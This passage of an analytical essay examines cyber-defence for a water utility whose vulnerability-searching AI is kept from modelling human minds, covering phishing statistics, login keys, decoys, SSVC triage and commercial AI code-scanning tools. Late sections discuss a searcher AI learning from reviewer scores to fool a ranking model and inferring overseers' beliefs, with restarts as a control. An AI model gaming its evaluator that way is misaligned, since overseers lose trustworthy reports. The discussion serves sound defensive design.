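The last step is a poor tradeoff, since it reduces the loss to thieves by 0.21 but raises the worst loss by 1.43. The table also shows that every method below the top row reduces the loss to thieves at the expense of a larger worst loss. Choosing one of them is a bet that the attacker is more likely to be a thief, or at least that thieves deserve equal consideration, and the managers may not want to make that bet with drinking water.

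Defenders can also hedge in different ways. Xu and colleagues' patrol planner lowers the value of a square when the prediction for it is uncertain, because rangers want to be reasonably sure of finding snares. They report that this improved detection by 30% on average, although that figure comes from scoring the plans with the model's own predictions, not from the field. The planner sends rangers away from places the model knows little about, which would most worry a defender preparing for the worst. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) instead uses past records to generate many realistic patterns of poaching and randomizes patrols so that poachers can't easily anticipate them.

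### Defences that move attacks elsewhere

*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2007) studies a defender who doesn't know the attacker's preferences and an attacker who can see the defences. Protecting one location makes an attack on the others more likely, so it is sometimes best to leave a location undefended, even when protecting it would be free.

Free protection can do harm in the three-site example. Suppose the utility is using the informed split when someone donates fences that raise the protection of the pumping station from 0.75 to 0.8 and of the yard from 0.25 to 0.4. Thieves can now gain only 1.8 at either site but can still gain 2 at the treatment works, so they go there, and the utility's loss rises from 1.5 to 10. To benefit from the fences, the utility would have to move some of the guard's time to the treatment works.

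This can't happen to the guarantee from worst-case allocation, because adding protection anywhere never increases the largest possible loss. This helps in practice when different people run the sites and buy fences without consulting each other. Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) found that a defender facing an unknown attacker prefers to allocate protection centrally.

They also found that the defender prefers to make its allocation public, because defences can't steer an attacker who doesn't know about them. The utility could publish the worst-case split as well. The limit of 3.75 holds even if the attacker has read that split, as long as the guard's location on any given night stays secret.

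## Attacks and defences that work through people

In those calculations, the night guard always does the job. A real guard might open the gate for a stranger in a contractor's jacket, and an AI that does not model minds can't work out which disguises would fool the guard. How much this matters depends on how many attacks work through people and on whether a defender has to predict what those people will do.

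### How many breaches involve people

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches, which the company defines as incidents with confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party. In the year to October 2025, 62% of them involved a human element. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) puts the share at 54% in healthcare and 68% in education.

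The 62% covers only unintentional contributions, because Verizon stopped counting malicious insiders in the 2024 edition of its report, according to SANS's *Tackling Modern Human Risks in Cybersecurity* (2024). It also seems to include many cases in which nobody fell for a trick. DomainTools, a security company, reproduces the 2025 edition's breakdown, in which the categories overlap. Credential abuse was the largest at 32%, ahead of social actions such as phishing (23%), errors (14%) and interaction with malware (7%).

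The first step of an attack is a more useful measure. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), from Google's incident-response business, gives independent figures from its own investigations in 2025:

| First step | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing by message | 16% | 6% (email only) |
| Deception in a live conversation | 6% | 11% (voice only) |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |
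| Insiders | Excluded | 6% |

Verizon excludes breaches caused by errors or deliberate misuse from its percentages, and Mandiant excludes cases where the first step is unknown. The cases Mandiant attributes to stolen credentials are typically ones where the first sign of trouble is an attacker logging in with a valid password. Verizon also found that attackers abused credentials at some point in 39% of breaches, three times the share that began that way.

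Deception was therefore the first step in about 22% of Verizon's cases and 17% of Mandiant's. Mandiant's true share is probably higher, because another 10% of its cases began with access a different group had already obtained. According to Kutscher's summary of the Mandiant findings, *M-Trends 2026* (2026), such groups often get in through malicious adverts or ClickFix, a fake web page that persuades people to paste a harmful command into their own computers.

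Insiders were involved in 12% of the breaches in Verizon's data, but most of those were mistakes. Deliberate misuse accounted for just under 4%, and its most common motive was convenience, as when someone emails company files home to keep working. Most of the malicious insiders in Mandiant's data were North Korean IT workers.

None of this measures the danger to the water supply. If someone poisoned the town without stealing any data, Verizon wouldn't count it as a breach.

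### Messages that a search can't find

The AI can check whether a malformed file crashes a program. But the effect of an email it drafts to the billing clerk depends on what the clerk believes, and a simulator that could predict that effect would be a model of the clerk's mind. Trying every message wouldn't help either, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰⁰ possible 50-word messages, and the AI couldn't tell which ones persuade.

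Verizon describes a common trick in which attackers sign an employee up for so much spam that the inbox becomes unusable. Someone claiming to be from the help desk then contacts the employee on Microsoft Teams, offers to fix the problem and asks to share the screen. The attackers don't need to run any malicious code, and the remote-access tool is usually one the organisation has approved. The spam helps only because it makes the offer believable, so an AI that treats employees as fixed rules would have no reason to connect the spam with the offer.

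The AI could use measured error rates to predict people's likely mistakes, though these rates have the same limits as response times for guards. In Verizon's data, the median click rate was 1.4% for simulated email phishing and about 2% for simulated attacks by phone or text, though the second figure comes from only 35 campaigns.

Even the lower rate gives a defender little comfort. If each of 50 employees has an independent 1.4% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one does is

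1 − 0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 51%.

After a few phishing attempts, someone will almost certainly have clicked. A better theory of persuasion might help the utility predict who is most likely to click, but the utility would still need to withstand the attack once someone did.

### People as unrestricted components

The utility can avoid predicting what its staff will do by treating each person as a component that may do anything their permissions allow, at any time and in any order. The AI then searches for losses that one such person could cause while everyone else follows the written procedure. The search is the same whether the person took a bribe, believed a fake email, made a mistake or lost a password. This is stricter than MulVAL, which lets administrators declare most users trustworthy.

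Payments are a good test because attackers often pose as suppliers and ask for a change of bank details. In Verizon's data from email security systems, such requests and similar payment scams make up about 3% of blocked attacks.

Suppose a clerk at the utility enters invoices and can change suppliers' bank details. A manager approves payments of $10,000 or more, but the approval screen shows only the supplier's name and the amount. Smaller payments go out automatically, and an IT administrator decides who has which role. The loss state is more than $50,000 in a month going to accounts that don't belong to a supplier the utility owes. The AI finds three ways for one person to cause it:

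1. The clerk changes the chlorine supplier's bank details, and the manager approves the next genuine invoice for $80,000.
2. The clerk enters six false invoices for $9,000 each, a total of $54,000.
3. The administrator gives one account both roles, then enters and approves a false payment.

Each path needs another control. With invented workloads, the cost might be:

| Control | Extra work in a year | Hours |
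|---|---|---|
| A second employee phones the supplier, on the number in the original contract, before new bank details take effect | 40 calls of 15 minutes | 10 |
| Once small payments reach $20,000 in a month, the manager checks the rest against delivery records | 300 checks of 2 minutes | 10 |
| A second administrator confirms every change of role | 60 checks of 5 minutes | 5 |

The safeguard takes 25 hours of work a year and delays some payments, but no single person can now cause the loss. The search did not have to find an email that would fool the clerk.

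Two people still can, such as the clerk and the employee who makes the phone calls. Guarding against any pair would need a third person at each step, which might double the hours. Counting people also overstates the protection if one trick can fool several of them. Suppose a fake request would fool each of the two employees 5% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, it fools both once in 400 attempts, but it could fool both as often as once in 20 if they rely on the same forged letter, as the two pumps rely on one cooling fan. The AI could find the shared letter by tracing where each person's information comes from, without judging how convincing the letter is.

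The rule is harder to apply where staff need broad powers. An operator may have to shut off a burst main at night, and a street could flood while they wait for a second person. A clerk who is allowed to read customers' bills can also repeat them to anyone, so the utility can only limit how many the clerk opens in an hour. The search will also miss the help-desk trick if nobody has listed sharing a screen with a stranger as something staff can do.

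### Login keys that don't depend on judgement

A password works for anyone who has it, and so does a six-digit code from a phone, so a fake login page can collect both and use them at once. For years, the main remedy was to train people to notice fake pages. Phishing-resistant login keys, which can be small USB devices or part of a phone or laptop, work differently:

1. When an employee registers, the device creates a private key for that site's address and gives the site the matching public key.
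2. At each login, the site sends a random number.
3. The browser tells the device which address the page came from.
4. The device signs the number and the address with the private key for that address, and the site checks the signature.

A fake page has a different address, so the device has no private key to use there. Even an employee who fully believes the page has nothing useful to type into it. This defence resembles Dolev and Yao's repair, which put the sender's name inside the encryption.

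Google began requiring physical security keys in early 2017 and said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had had a work account successfully phished since then. A before-and-after record from one company can't rule out other causes, but a 2022 attack on the internet company Cloudflare shows more directly how keys stop phishing. At least 76 employees received convincing text messages within a minute, and three entered their passwords on a fake login page. The attackers still couldn't log in because Cloudflare also required a key, so the defence didn't depend on predicting which employees would believe the message.

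Attackers now try to go around the login. Mandiant describes one group that phoned help desks, posed as employees and asked for new passwords and changes to the employees' login protection. Another group persuaded people to authorise a malicious version of a legitimate application, giving the malicious version its own access to company data. Kutscher also reports that attackers steal session cookies, the small files that keep someone logged in after they have used their key. The utility would have to treat its help desk as another unrestricted component and require more than a phone call to replace a key.

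Incomplete deployment of multifactor login is another weakness. In one dataset Verizon examined, 37% of organisations had it switched off for at least one administrator account on a cloud service.

### Decoys and what attackers believe

Some defences depend on what the attacker believes. A decoy, for example, is a fake machine that looks real from outside, so that intruders waste time on it and reveal themselves. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues) describes the design of a large experiment on decoys with red teamers, professionals who attack networks to test them. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses how far the attackers got.

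The analysis includes 123 of the 139 participants. Each spent a day attacking a separate copy of a network with 50 real machines. For half the groups, the researchers added 50 decoys, which answered scans like real machines, but attacks on them never succeeded. The researchers also told half the groups that there might be deception on the network, whether or not there was any.

| Group | People | Average successful exploits reported | Average alerts for one common exploit, real machines |
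|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

Decoys made a significant difference to both measures. The paper gives overall averages of 6.5 successful exploits without decoys and 1.4 with them. The 1.4 figure can't be a plain average of the two groups with decoys, since it is lower than the figure for either group, but there were clearly fewer successful exploits with decoys. A warning without decoys had no statistically significant effect, although one participant in that group complained of a network "filled with deception".

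People who faced decoys and had been warned generally made the least progress. They set off their first decoy alert after about 12 minutes, compared with 21 for those who had not been warned, apparently because some went looking for the deception. One person who identified decoys also mistook several real machines for fakes.

Some of the smaller effects may be chance, because Ferguson-Walter and colleagues ran many comparisons and left out most of the non-significant ones. The participants also faced no risk of arrest and had one day, while more than half said their usual jobs last a week or longer. A patient intruder might learn to recognise such simple decoys.

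Much of the benefit doesn't require psychology. Half the machines were decoys, and 52% of the commands that named a machine's address named a decoy, about what random choice would produce. If an intruder can't tell the machines apart, the chance that the first three they attack are all real is

(50/100) × (49/99) × (48/98) ≈ 12%.

The AI could calculate this and check whether any scan can tell a decoy from a real machine, much as the encryption game tests whether an attacker can tell two messages apart. Every participant who faced decoys triggered a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. Scanning the network could be enough to trigger an alert, so an intruder who scanned less might stay hidden longer.

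Exploiting attackers' biases is a more ambitious idea. *ReSCIND*, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began in 2023 and is due to run for 45 months. Its contractors build sensors to detect biases in an attacker's behaviour and triggers to set them off. The programme has run more than 20 studies with human participants.

One team ran an experiment with triggers, a second without them and a third with improved ones (*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments*, 2025). *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025) reports that attackers who met triggers got less far into the network (p = 0.0495) and set off more intrusion alerts. A trigger aimed at loss aversion, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, was particularly effective at tempting attackers into fast but risky choices. The evidence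 is thin, because the p-value is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05 and the separate experiments may have attracted different people.

Charles River Analytics' *How cyberpsychology is shaping the future of cyber defense* describes five studies by another contractor. The two most effective used loss aversion and the assumption that outdated machines are easy targets. The company calls the approach proven but gives no figures for how well it worked.

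Using the outdated machine as a decoy hardly requires a theory of bias, since unpatched machines really are easier to break into. An AI could put decoys wherever it would search first itself. Exploiting loss aversion is different, because the defender has to know what the attacker feels they have gained. IARPA wants algorithms that adapt such triggers automatically, and an AI that learned to do so would be learning to manipulate people. The utility's engineers presumably have the same biases as its attackers, so this defence conflicts more directly than any other with the reasons for the ban.

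### Noticing an attack under way

A detector has to decide which events deserve attention. Ideally, it would rank each event *e* by

P(e | attack) / P(e | normal),

which is how much more likely the event is during an attack than on an ordinary day. Anomaly detection estimates only the bottom half, from a record of normal behaviour. Detection built on known techniques tries to supply the top half, often from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers have done.

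Here are two events with invented probabilities:

| Event | Normal day | Day of an attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer opens a 20-year-old drawing | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Someone copies the entire billing file | 0.01 | 0.5 | 50 |

An anomaly detector ranks the drawing first because it is rarer, although the drawing provides no evidence of an attack. Ranking by rarity alone gives the same order as assuming that attackers are equally likely to do anything, much like leaving threat out of the risk formula. It also produces many false alarms. If 1,000 harmless events each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening on a given day, the detector will raise about one false alarm a day. Decoy alerts largely avoid this problem because legitimate users have no reason to touch a decoy.

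Known techniques still account for many attacks. Verizon and Anthropic studied 793 people or groups that had misused Anthropic's AI for cyberattacks. In the median case, the technique they wanted help with already appeared in 55 known tools, and fewer than 2.5% of the cases involved a technique with one known tool or none. But the researchers sorted behaviour into ATT&CK's categories, so they couldn't have identified a technique outside them.

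Attackers can also avoid known malicious tools. Verizon found them turning to the remote-access software that employees use. Kutscher recommends looking for departures from normal behaviour instead of relying on fixed signs of past attacks. This approach probably works better on the plant's control network than on its office network, because pumps and controllers exchange much the same messages every day.

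Past behaviour is a poor guide to what is normal if it includes the intruder's own activity. Kutscher reports that intrusions by spies and North Korean IT workers lasted a median of 122 days before anyone discovered them. An employee who has been stealing files since the first week may look normal. When people with access to sensitive data leave, Verizon suggests reviewing their recent activity, a simple check that it says has caught numerous breaches.

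The mind-blind design has another source for the ratio's numerator, since each attack path it finds is also a list of events to watch for. An outside login to the maintenance server, followed by a new chlorine dose, should trigger an alarm even if nobody has ever attacked a plant that way. The utility would still miss attacks that follow paths the search didn't find.

People may be too slow to respond to some alarms. The median delay in passing access from one criminal group to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Kutscher. An automatic response could disconnect the maintenance server in that time, but an attacker might trigger it to lock out the engineers. The utility should therefore include the response in the plant model and search again.

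### The $1.5 million transfer

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that an attacker had broken into a bank customer's email account and made spoof phone calls to support a $1.5 million wire transfer. Its Mythos Preview model helped the bank detect and stop the payment. Anthropic didn't explain what the model noticed, so it is unclear whether detecting the fraud required understanding people. An unusual destination for the payment might have been enough to reveal it.

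Under the unrestricted-component rule, the bank would assume that the customer's email account could send anything and that a caller could sound like anyone. It would release a large payment to a new account only after the customer confirmed the amount and destination with a login key, or after staff called a number already on file. Either check would probably have stopped this attacker, who seems to have controlled the email account but not the customer's key or phone.

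The rule protects less when an attacker persuades the real customer to send the money, because the customer will confirm the payment. The bank also can't take away the customer's permission to spend, as it could an employee's. It can delay the transfer or ask what it is for, but someone at the bank has to know what fraudsters tell their victims to say in order to choose a question that a coached customer won't answer smoothly.

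## Supplying knowledge of attackers from outside the AI

The bank needs to know what fraudsters tell their victims, and a person can supply that knowledge because the ban on modelling minds covers only the AI that searches. The utility's managers can likewise talk to the police, read about ransomware gangs and form opinions about who might want to poison the town. It would be wasteful to ignore what they know, but they need a way to use it without teaching it to the AI.

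There are at least four ways to try:

| Arrangement | What the searcher receives | What it could infer about attackers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People re-weight the finished list | Nothing | Nothing | Expert time on every list |
| A program applies a fixed table of likelihoods after the search | Nothing | Nothing | New flaws have no history, and the table ages |
| A separate, weaker model ranks the list | Nothing | Nothing | Ranking errors, and a second AI to guard |
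| People write a threat model before the search | The document | Whatever its writers assumed | The search may neglect what the document plays down |

People's opinions do not reach the AI in a single search. But when the utility repairs the plant and searches again, those opinions can reach the AI through the repairs people chose to make.

### Re-weighting by hand

*Using LLMs to Secure Source Code* (Yan, 2026), a talk about Anthropic's work with dozens of organisations, gives the example of an imaginary service that looks up customers' orders. The AI finds that someone could insert database commands into an order number, and rates both the impact and the likelihood as high. A human reviewer keeps the impact rating but changes the likelihood to low, because a firewall blocks such commands and nobody can reach the service from the internet.

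Both facts describe the network, so a mind-blind AI could have been given them from the start, as with the overrated flaws in Temporal Server and MinIO. Much of what reviewers add may therefore be missing facts about the system, and the rest knowledge of attackers. The utility could ask reviewers to record the two separately, so that facts like "the firewall blocks this" can go back to the AI while judgments like "nobody would bother" stay with the people who do the ranking.

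Re-weighting 1,000 findings at five minutes each would take about 83 hours. Yan advises giving developers only the 10 or 20 most serious flaws, but if the managers also read only the AI's top 20, their knowledge can't affect the ranking of anything below that. If the AI ranked a flaw 300th, it would stay there even if a local gang used it every week.

Yan reports that product engineers and security engineers may disagree about what "high severity" means, and recommends that they agree on the rules and write them down.

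### One decision through SSVC

Once the rules are on paper, a program can apply them in no time. EPSS scores could serve as the table for flaws in the public catalogue, but Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a method from Carnegie Mellon University and CISA, suits the design better because it keeps its inputs apart. The version in CISA (2022) asks four questions about a flaw:

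- **Exploitation:** have attackers used it (active), has someone published a way to use it (public proof of concept), or neither (none)?
- **Automatable:** could an attacker reliably automate every step from finding targets to breaking in?
- **Technical impact:** does it give partial or total control of the affected component?
- **Mission and well-being:** is the potential harm to essential services and to people low, medium or high?

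A decision tree assigns one of four outcomes to each of the 36 possible combinations of answers. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and "Track*" means the same with closer monitoring. "Attend" means fixing it sooner than normal, and "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible.

Suppose an outsider needs no password to exploit the flaw in the utility's maintenance server, which leads to the chlorine controller, so the attack is easy to automate. The flaw gives an attacker total control of the server, and a chlorine overdose could kill several people, so the last answer is "high". For comparison, suppose attackers elsewhere are already using the flaw in the billing portal, which the managers rate as medium.

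| Flaw | Exploitation | Automatable | Technical impact | Mission and well-being | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance server | None | Yes | Total | High | Attend |
| Maintenance server, after someone publishes attack code | Public proof of concept | Yes | Total | High | Attend |
| Maintenance server, after attackers use it | Active | Yes | Total | High | Act |
| Billing portal | Active | Yes | Total | Medium | Act |

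The billing flaw therefore takes priority over the one that could poison people. Four of the 36 combinations lead to "Act", and all four require active exploitation, so a flaw that only the utility's AI knows about can never be rated "Act", however many people it could kill.

Because the inputs are separate, the utility can fix this by answering "active" for every flaw, the worst-case assumption. Of the 12 combinations that remain, four lead to "Act", five to "Attend" and three to "Track". The tree therefore still sorts the findings, using only facts about the software and the managers' values. Answering "none" for every flaw would work badly, since nine of the 12 would come out as "Track".

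Assumptions about attackers still get into the other inputs. CISA's guide states that mission and well-being together determine whether exploitation is likely, although it defines the two only in terms of importance and harm. The mismatch may just be careless drafting. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* describes Carnegie Mellon's own version, in which software suppliers also rate a flaw's "utility", meaning how much an adversary would gain from it relative to the effort. A flaw scores higher if each affected system is rich in resources, which makes sense for a thief but may not matter to a saboteur.

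CISA's June 2026 directive instead uses a table, set out in CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE*, that has no input for mission value. Suppose a flaw gives total control, an attacker could automate the exploit, and outsiders can't reach the machine directly. The deadline is 60 days, or three days plus a check for intruders if the flaw is in the KEV catalogue. A controller that doses drinking water would get the same deadline as one that runs a lobby fountain. The directive binds only federal civilian agencies, so the utility can keep the older tree, which has a place for human-set values.

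Someone also has to fill in any such table. In its directive *BOD 26-04* (2026), CISA promises public answers to three of the directive's four questions for every flaw in the CVE catalogue. VulnCheck, which sells such answers, found them for only 45.8% of those flaws. The utility will have to supply every answer itself for flaws in its own plant.

### A second model that ranks

The utility could have another AI fill in the table, and that AI may know about attackers provided it isn't good enough to do the search. The proposers of the ban worried most about a single system that is very capable and understands people, and dividing the work puts those two abilities in separate systems.

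The ranking model could still be dangerous, because it would hold a list of every known way to poison the town. The utility could withhold the steps of each attack path and send the model only the loss the path would cause and the effort and access it requires. This would probably make the ranking worse, since a detail in the steps might show that a known group already works that way.

Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting the Priorities*, tested four language models on the SSVC questions, three of them small models chosen for their low price. They used 384 real flaws, 12 styles of prompt and three imaginary owners: a power plant, a supermarket and a leisure centre. Running each combination three times took 165,888 queries. The models answered the four questions, and a program then applied the tree, so a person could trace a bad decision to a particular answer.

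Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash did best of the four models in every category. Its top scores, where 1 is perfect, were 0.79 for exploitation, 0.66 for automation, 0.65 for technical impact and 0.43 for mission and well-being. The other three models overrated the urgency of flaws more often than they got it right. With the power plant as owner, all four models matched the correct decisions exactly barely more often than chance.

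These models are now very old, and a cheap model today would presumably do much better. The order of their scores still gives mild support for letting people set the values. The models did best on exploitation, where the prompt included information about known exploits, and worst on what matters to the owner, even though the prompt described the owner. The support is only mild because the public data doesn't include correct answers for mission and well-being, so the researchers had to invent them.

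The ranking model should not send its scores back to the searcher, however good the model is. A searcher that learned from the scores could discover which reports score well and use that to fool the model, especially if the model is weak.

### Threat models that the AI drafts

Commercial tools mostly introduce knowledge of attackers before they search for flaws. OpenAI released Codex Security, its tool for finding flaws in code, in March 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The tool drafts a threat model, here a short document about the program, and uses it to guide the search. According to OpenAI's *Codex Security*, the document covers attackers' entry points, trust boundaries, sensitive data and important code paths.

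People usually edit the draft only after the first scan. OpenAI's *Codex Security setup* tells teams to wait for that scan, which can take a few hours, and then correct the draft to match their architecture and business. The edits affect what later scans look for and how the tool ranks the results.

Most of this would be acceptable for a mind-blind AI. The sample in OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* describes a service that changes customers' accounts, accepts file uploads and checks identities through an internal system. Those are facts about what an outsider can reach. But the sample ends with an instruction to focus on identity checks, uploads and connections between services. An engineer might write that instruction because the upload code is old and messy, or because criminals often target uploads. The AI would search the same places either way, and if it knew enough about engineers,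 it could guess the reason.

Anthropic's product works in much the same way. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, the threat model determines what the tool flags and how it rates each finding. The published severity levels describe attackers only by ability. For example, a flaw is critical if anyone on the network can exploit it without a login, a victim's help or special conditions, and doing so lets them both read and change data.

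Anthropic also publishes the Defending Code Reference Harness, open-source software that teams can adapt for their own use. Yan's talk describes the method behind such tools. The model first reads a system's documents, code and patches for past flaws. It then interviews the person who knows the system best, asking what could happen that nobody planned for and which apparent risks another control already covers.

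The interview is a good way to collect facts that nobody has written down, but a mind-blind searcher couldn't conduct it, because an interviewer has to understand what the expert means and will hear plenty about suspected attackers. A separate model, like the outer program in Drexler's sketch, would have to do it, and someone would then have to remove the opinions about attackers before the searcher saw the notes. The utility could keep one document for the searcher, with the entry points, accounts, permissions and loss states, and another for the people doing the ranking, with the suspects and priorities. Without the second document, the searcher would spend some of its time on places that no likely attacker would try.

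No current product seems to make this separation. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* advertises threat models together with attribution, which means working out who is behind an attack, so that analysts start with more context. The closest thing is the barrier Yan recommends between the AI that searches for flaws and the AI that verifies its findings. The verifier sees the suspected flaw but none of the searcher's reasoning, so it can't be swayed by a persuasive argument. The barrier protects the verification but doesn't keep the searcher from learning about people.

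### What improved during OpenAI's trial

OpenAI reported that while Codex Security was in testing, the rate of findings with overrated severity fell by more than 90% and the rate of false positives fell by more than 50%. If editable threat models caused these drops, that would be a strong argument for giving the searcher more information.

OpenAI doesn't say what caused it. The company improved how users supply context during the trial, but it also describes the tool testing suspected flaws in an isolated copy of the program, which alone could reduce false positives. The underlying model may have changed too. In Yan's examples, one team reached 90% true positives with a well-documented threat model, and another got close to 100% by letting the AI run tools and check its own findings, but neither result comes from a controlled comparison.

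The 90% reduction is also hard to interpret without a starting point, since a fall from 50% to 5% and a fall from 5% to 0.5% would both qualify. OpenAI also gives no figure for underrated or missed flaws, and a tool that rated everything lower would overrate less often. A useful test would run the same model on the same programs with no document, with a document containing only facts about the system, and with one that also described likely attackers. If the facts-only document accounted for most of the improvement, the mind-blind design would lose little.

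### Learning from what people fix

Opinions about attackers are harder to see in user feedback than in a threat model, which people can check. When a user changes how critical a finding is, Codex Security can use the change to refine the threat model for later scans. In Claude Security, a finding doesn't come back once someone dismisses it, even if they dismissed it because the company had accepted the risk. Both features save people from repeating corrections, and both give the tool information about what its users care about.

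An AI can infer what managers believe about attackers from a few of their choices about what to fix first. In the ranking example, suppose managers who want to minimise expected loss fix finding B (a loss of 40 for 10 hours' work) before A (a loss of 100 for 1,000 hours). They must think that fewer than 40% of the attackers who can spend 10 hours can also spend 1,000. If they then fix A before another 10-hour flaw with a loss of 20, they must think the share is above 20%. An AI that saw both choices could place their estimate between 20% and 40% without reading anything about attackers.

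The AI could also learn the wrong lesson from which flaws people fix. Suppose it first splits its time equally between the office network and the plant, and finds flaws equally fast in both. People fix 80% of the office flaws but only 20% of the plant flaws, because repairs at the plant require a shutdown. If the AI then divides its time in each search in proportion to the fixes from the previous one, the plant gets 20% of the second search, 6% of the third and 1.5% of the fourth, even though nobody decided that the plant was safe. The managers would see fewer plant flaws each time and might take that as good news.

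An AI that learns from people's choices also cannot provide the independent audit that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted. The most thorough remedy is Drexler's proposal to restart the AI from the same saved state before every search. The AI then reports every unfixed flaw again, including those people have dismissed, but a simple program can remove the repeats before anyone reads the list. The larger drawback is the extra computation, because each search starts over.

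Restarting the AI doesn't stop it from learning what people were thinking if it can read the code's history. Codex Security works backwards through past changes, and Yan recommends giving the model old patches so that it can look for similar unfixed flaws. Those patches also show what people thought was worth fixing, and how quickly. A strict design would supply only the current version of the code, and the AI would lose the patches' clues to other flaws. Even the current version reveals a little, since heavy protection on one part and none on another suggests what somebody was afraid of.

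A looser design would return some results to the AI. The utility could tell the AI whether each attack path worked on a copy of the plant, because that result doesn't depend on a manager's judgment. The utility would have to test every path or a random sample, since testing only the worrying ones would reveal which ones worried people. Reviewers could also send back facts such as the firewall rule, but they will tend to look up facts about findings they already want to dismiss. Having someone who hasn't seen the ranking write the facts would help, but it would take another person's time.

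If the utility still wants a searcher that learns from its choices, it can limit the damage by reserving a fifth of every search for an equal split, which would keep the plant's share from falling below 10%. The AI would still learn the managers' assumptions about attackers, but it would keep looking in places where those assumptions might be wrong.

All of these measures apply only to the utility's own copy of the AI. If the company that supplies the AI trains its next version on customers' decisions about what to fix, that version will have learned the opinions of thousands of security teams before the utility receives it, and restarting it won't remove them.
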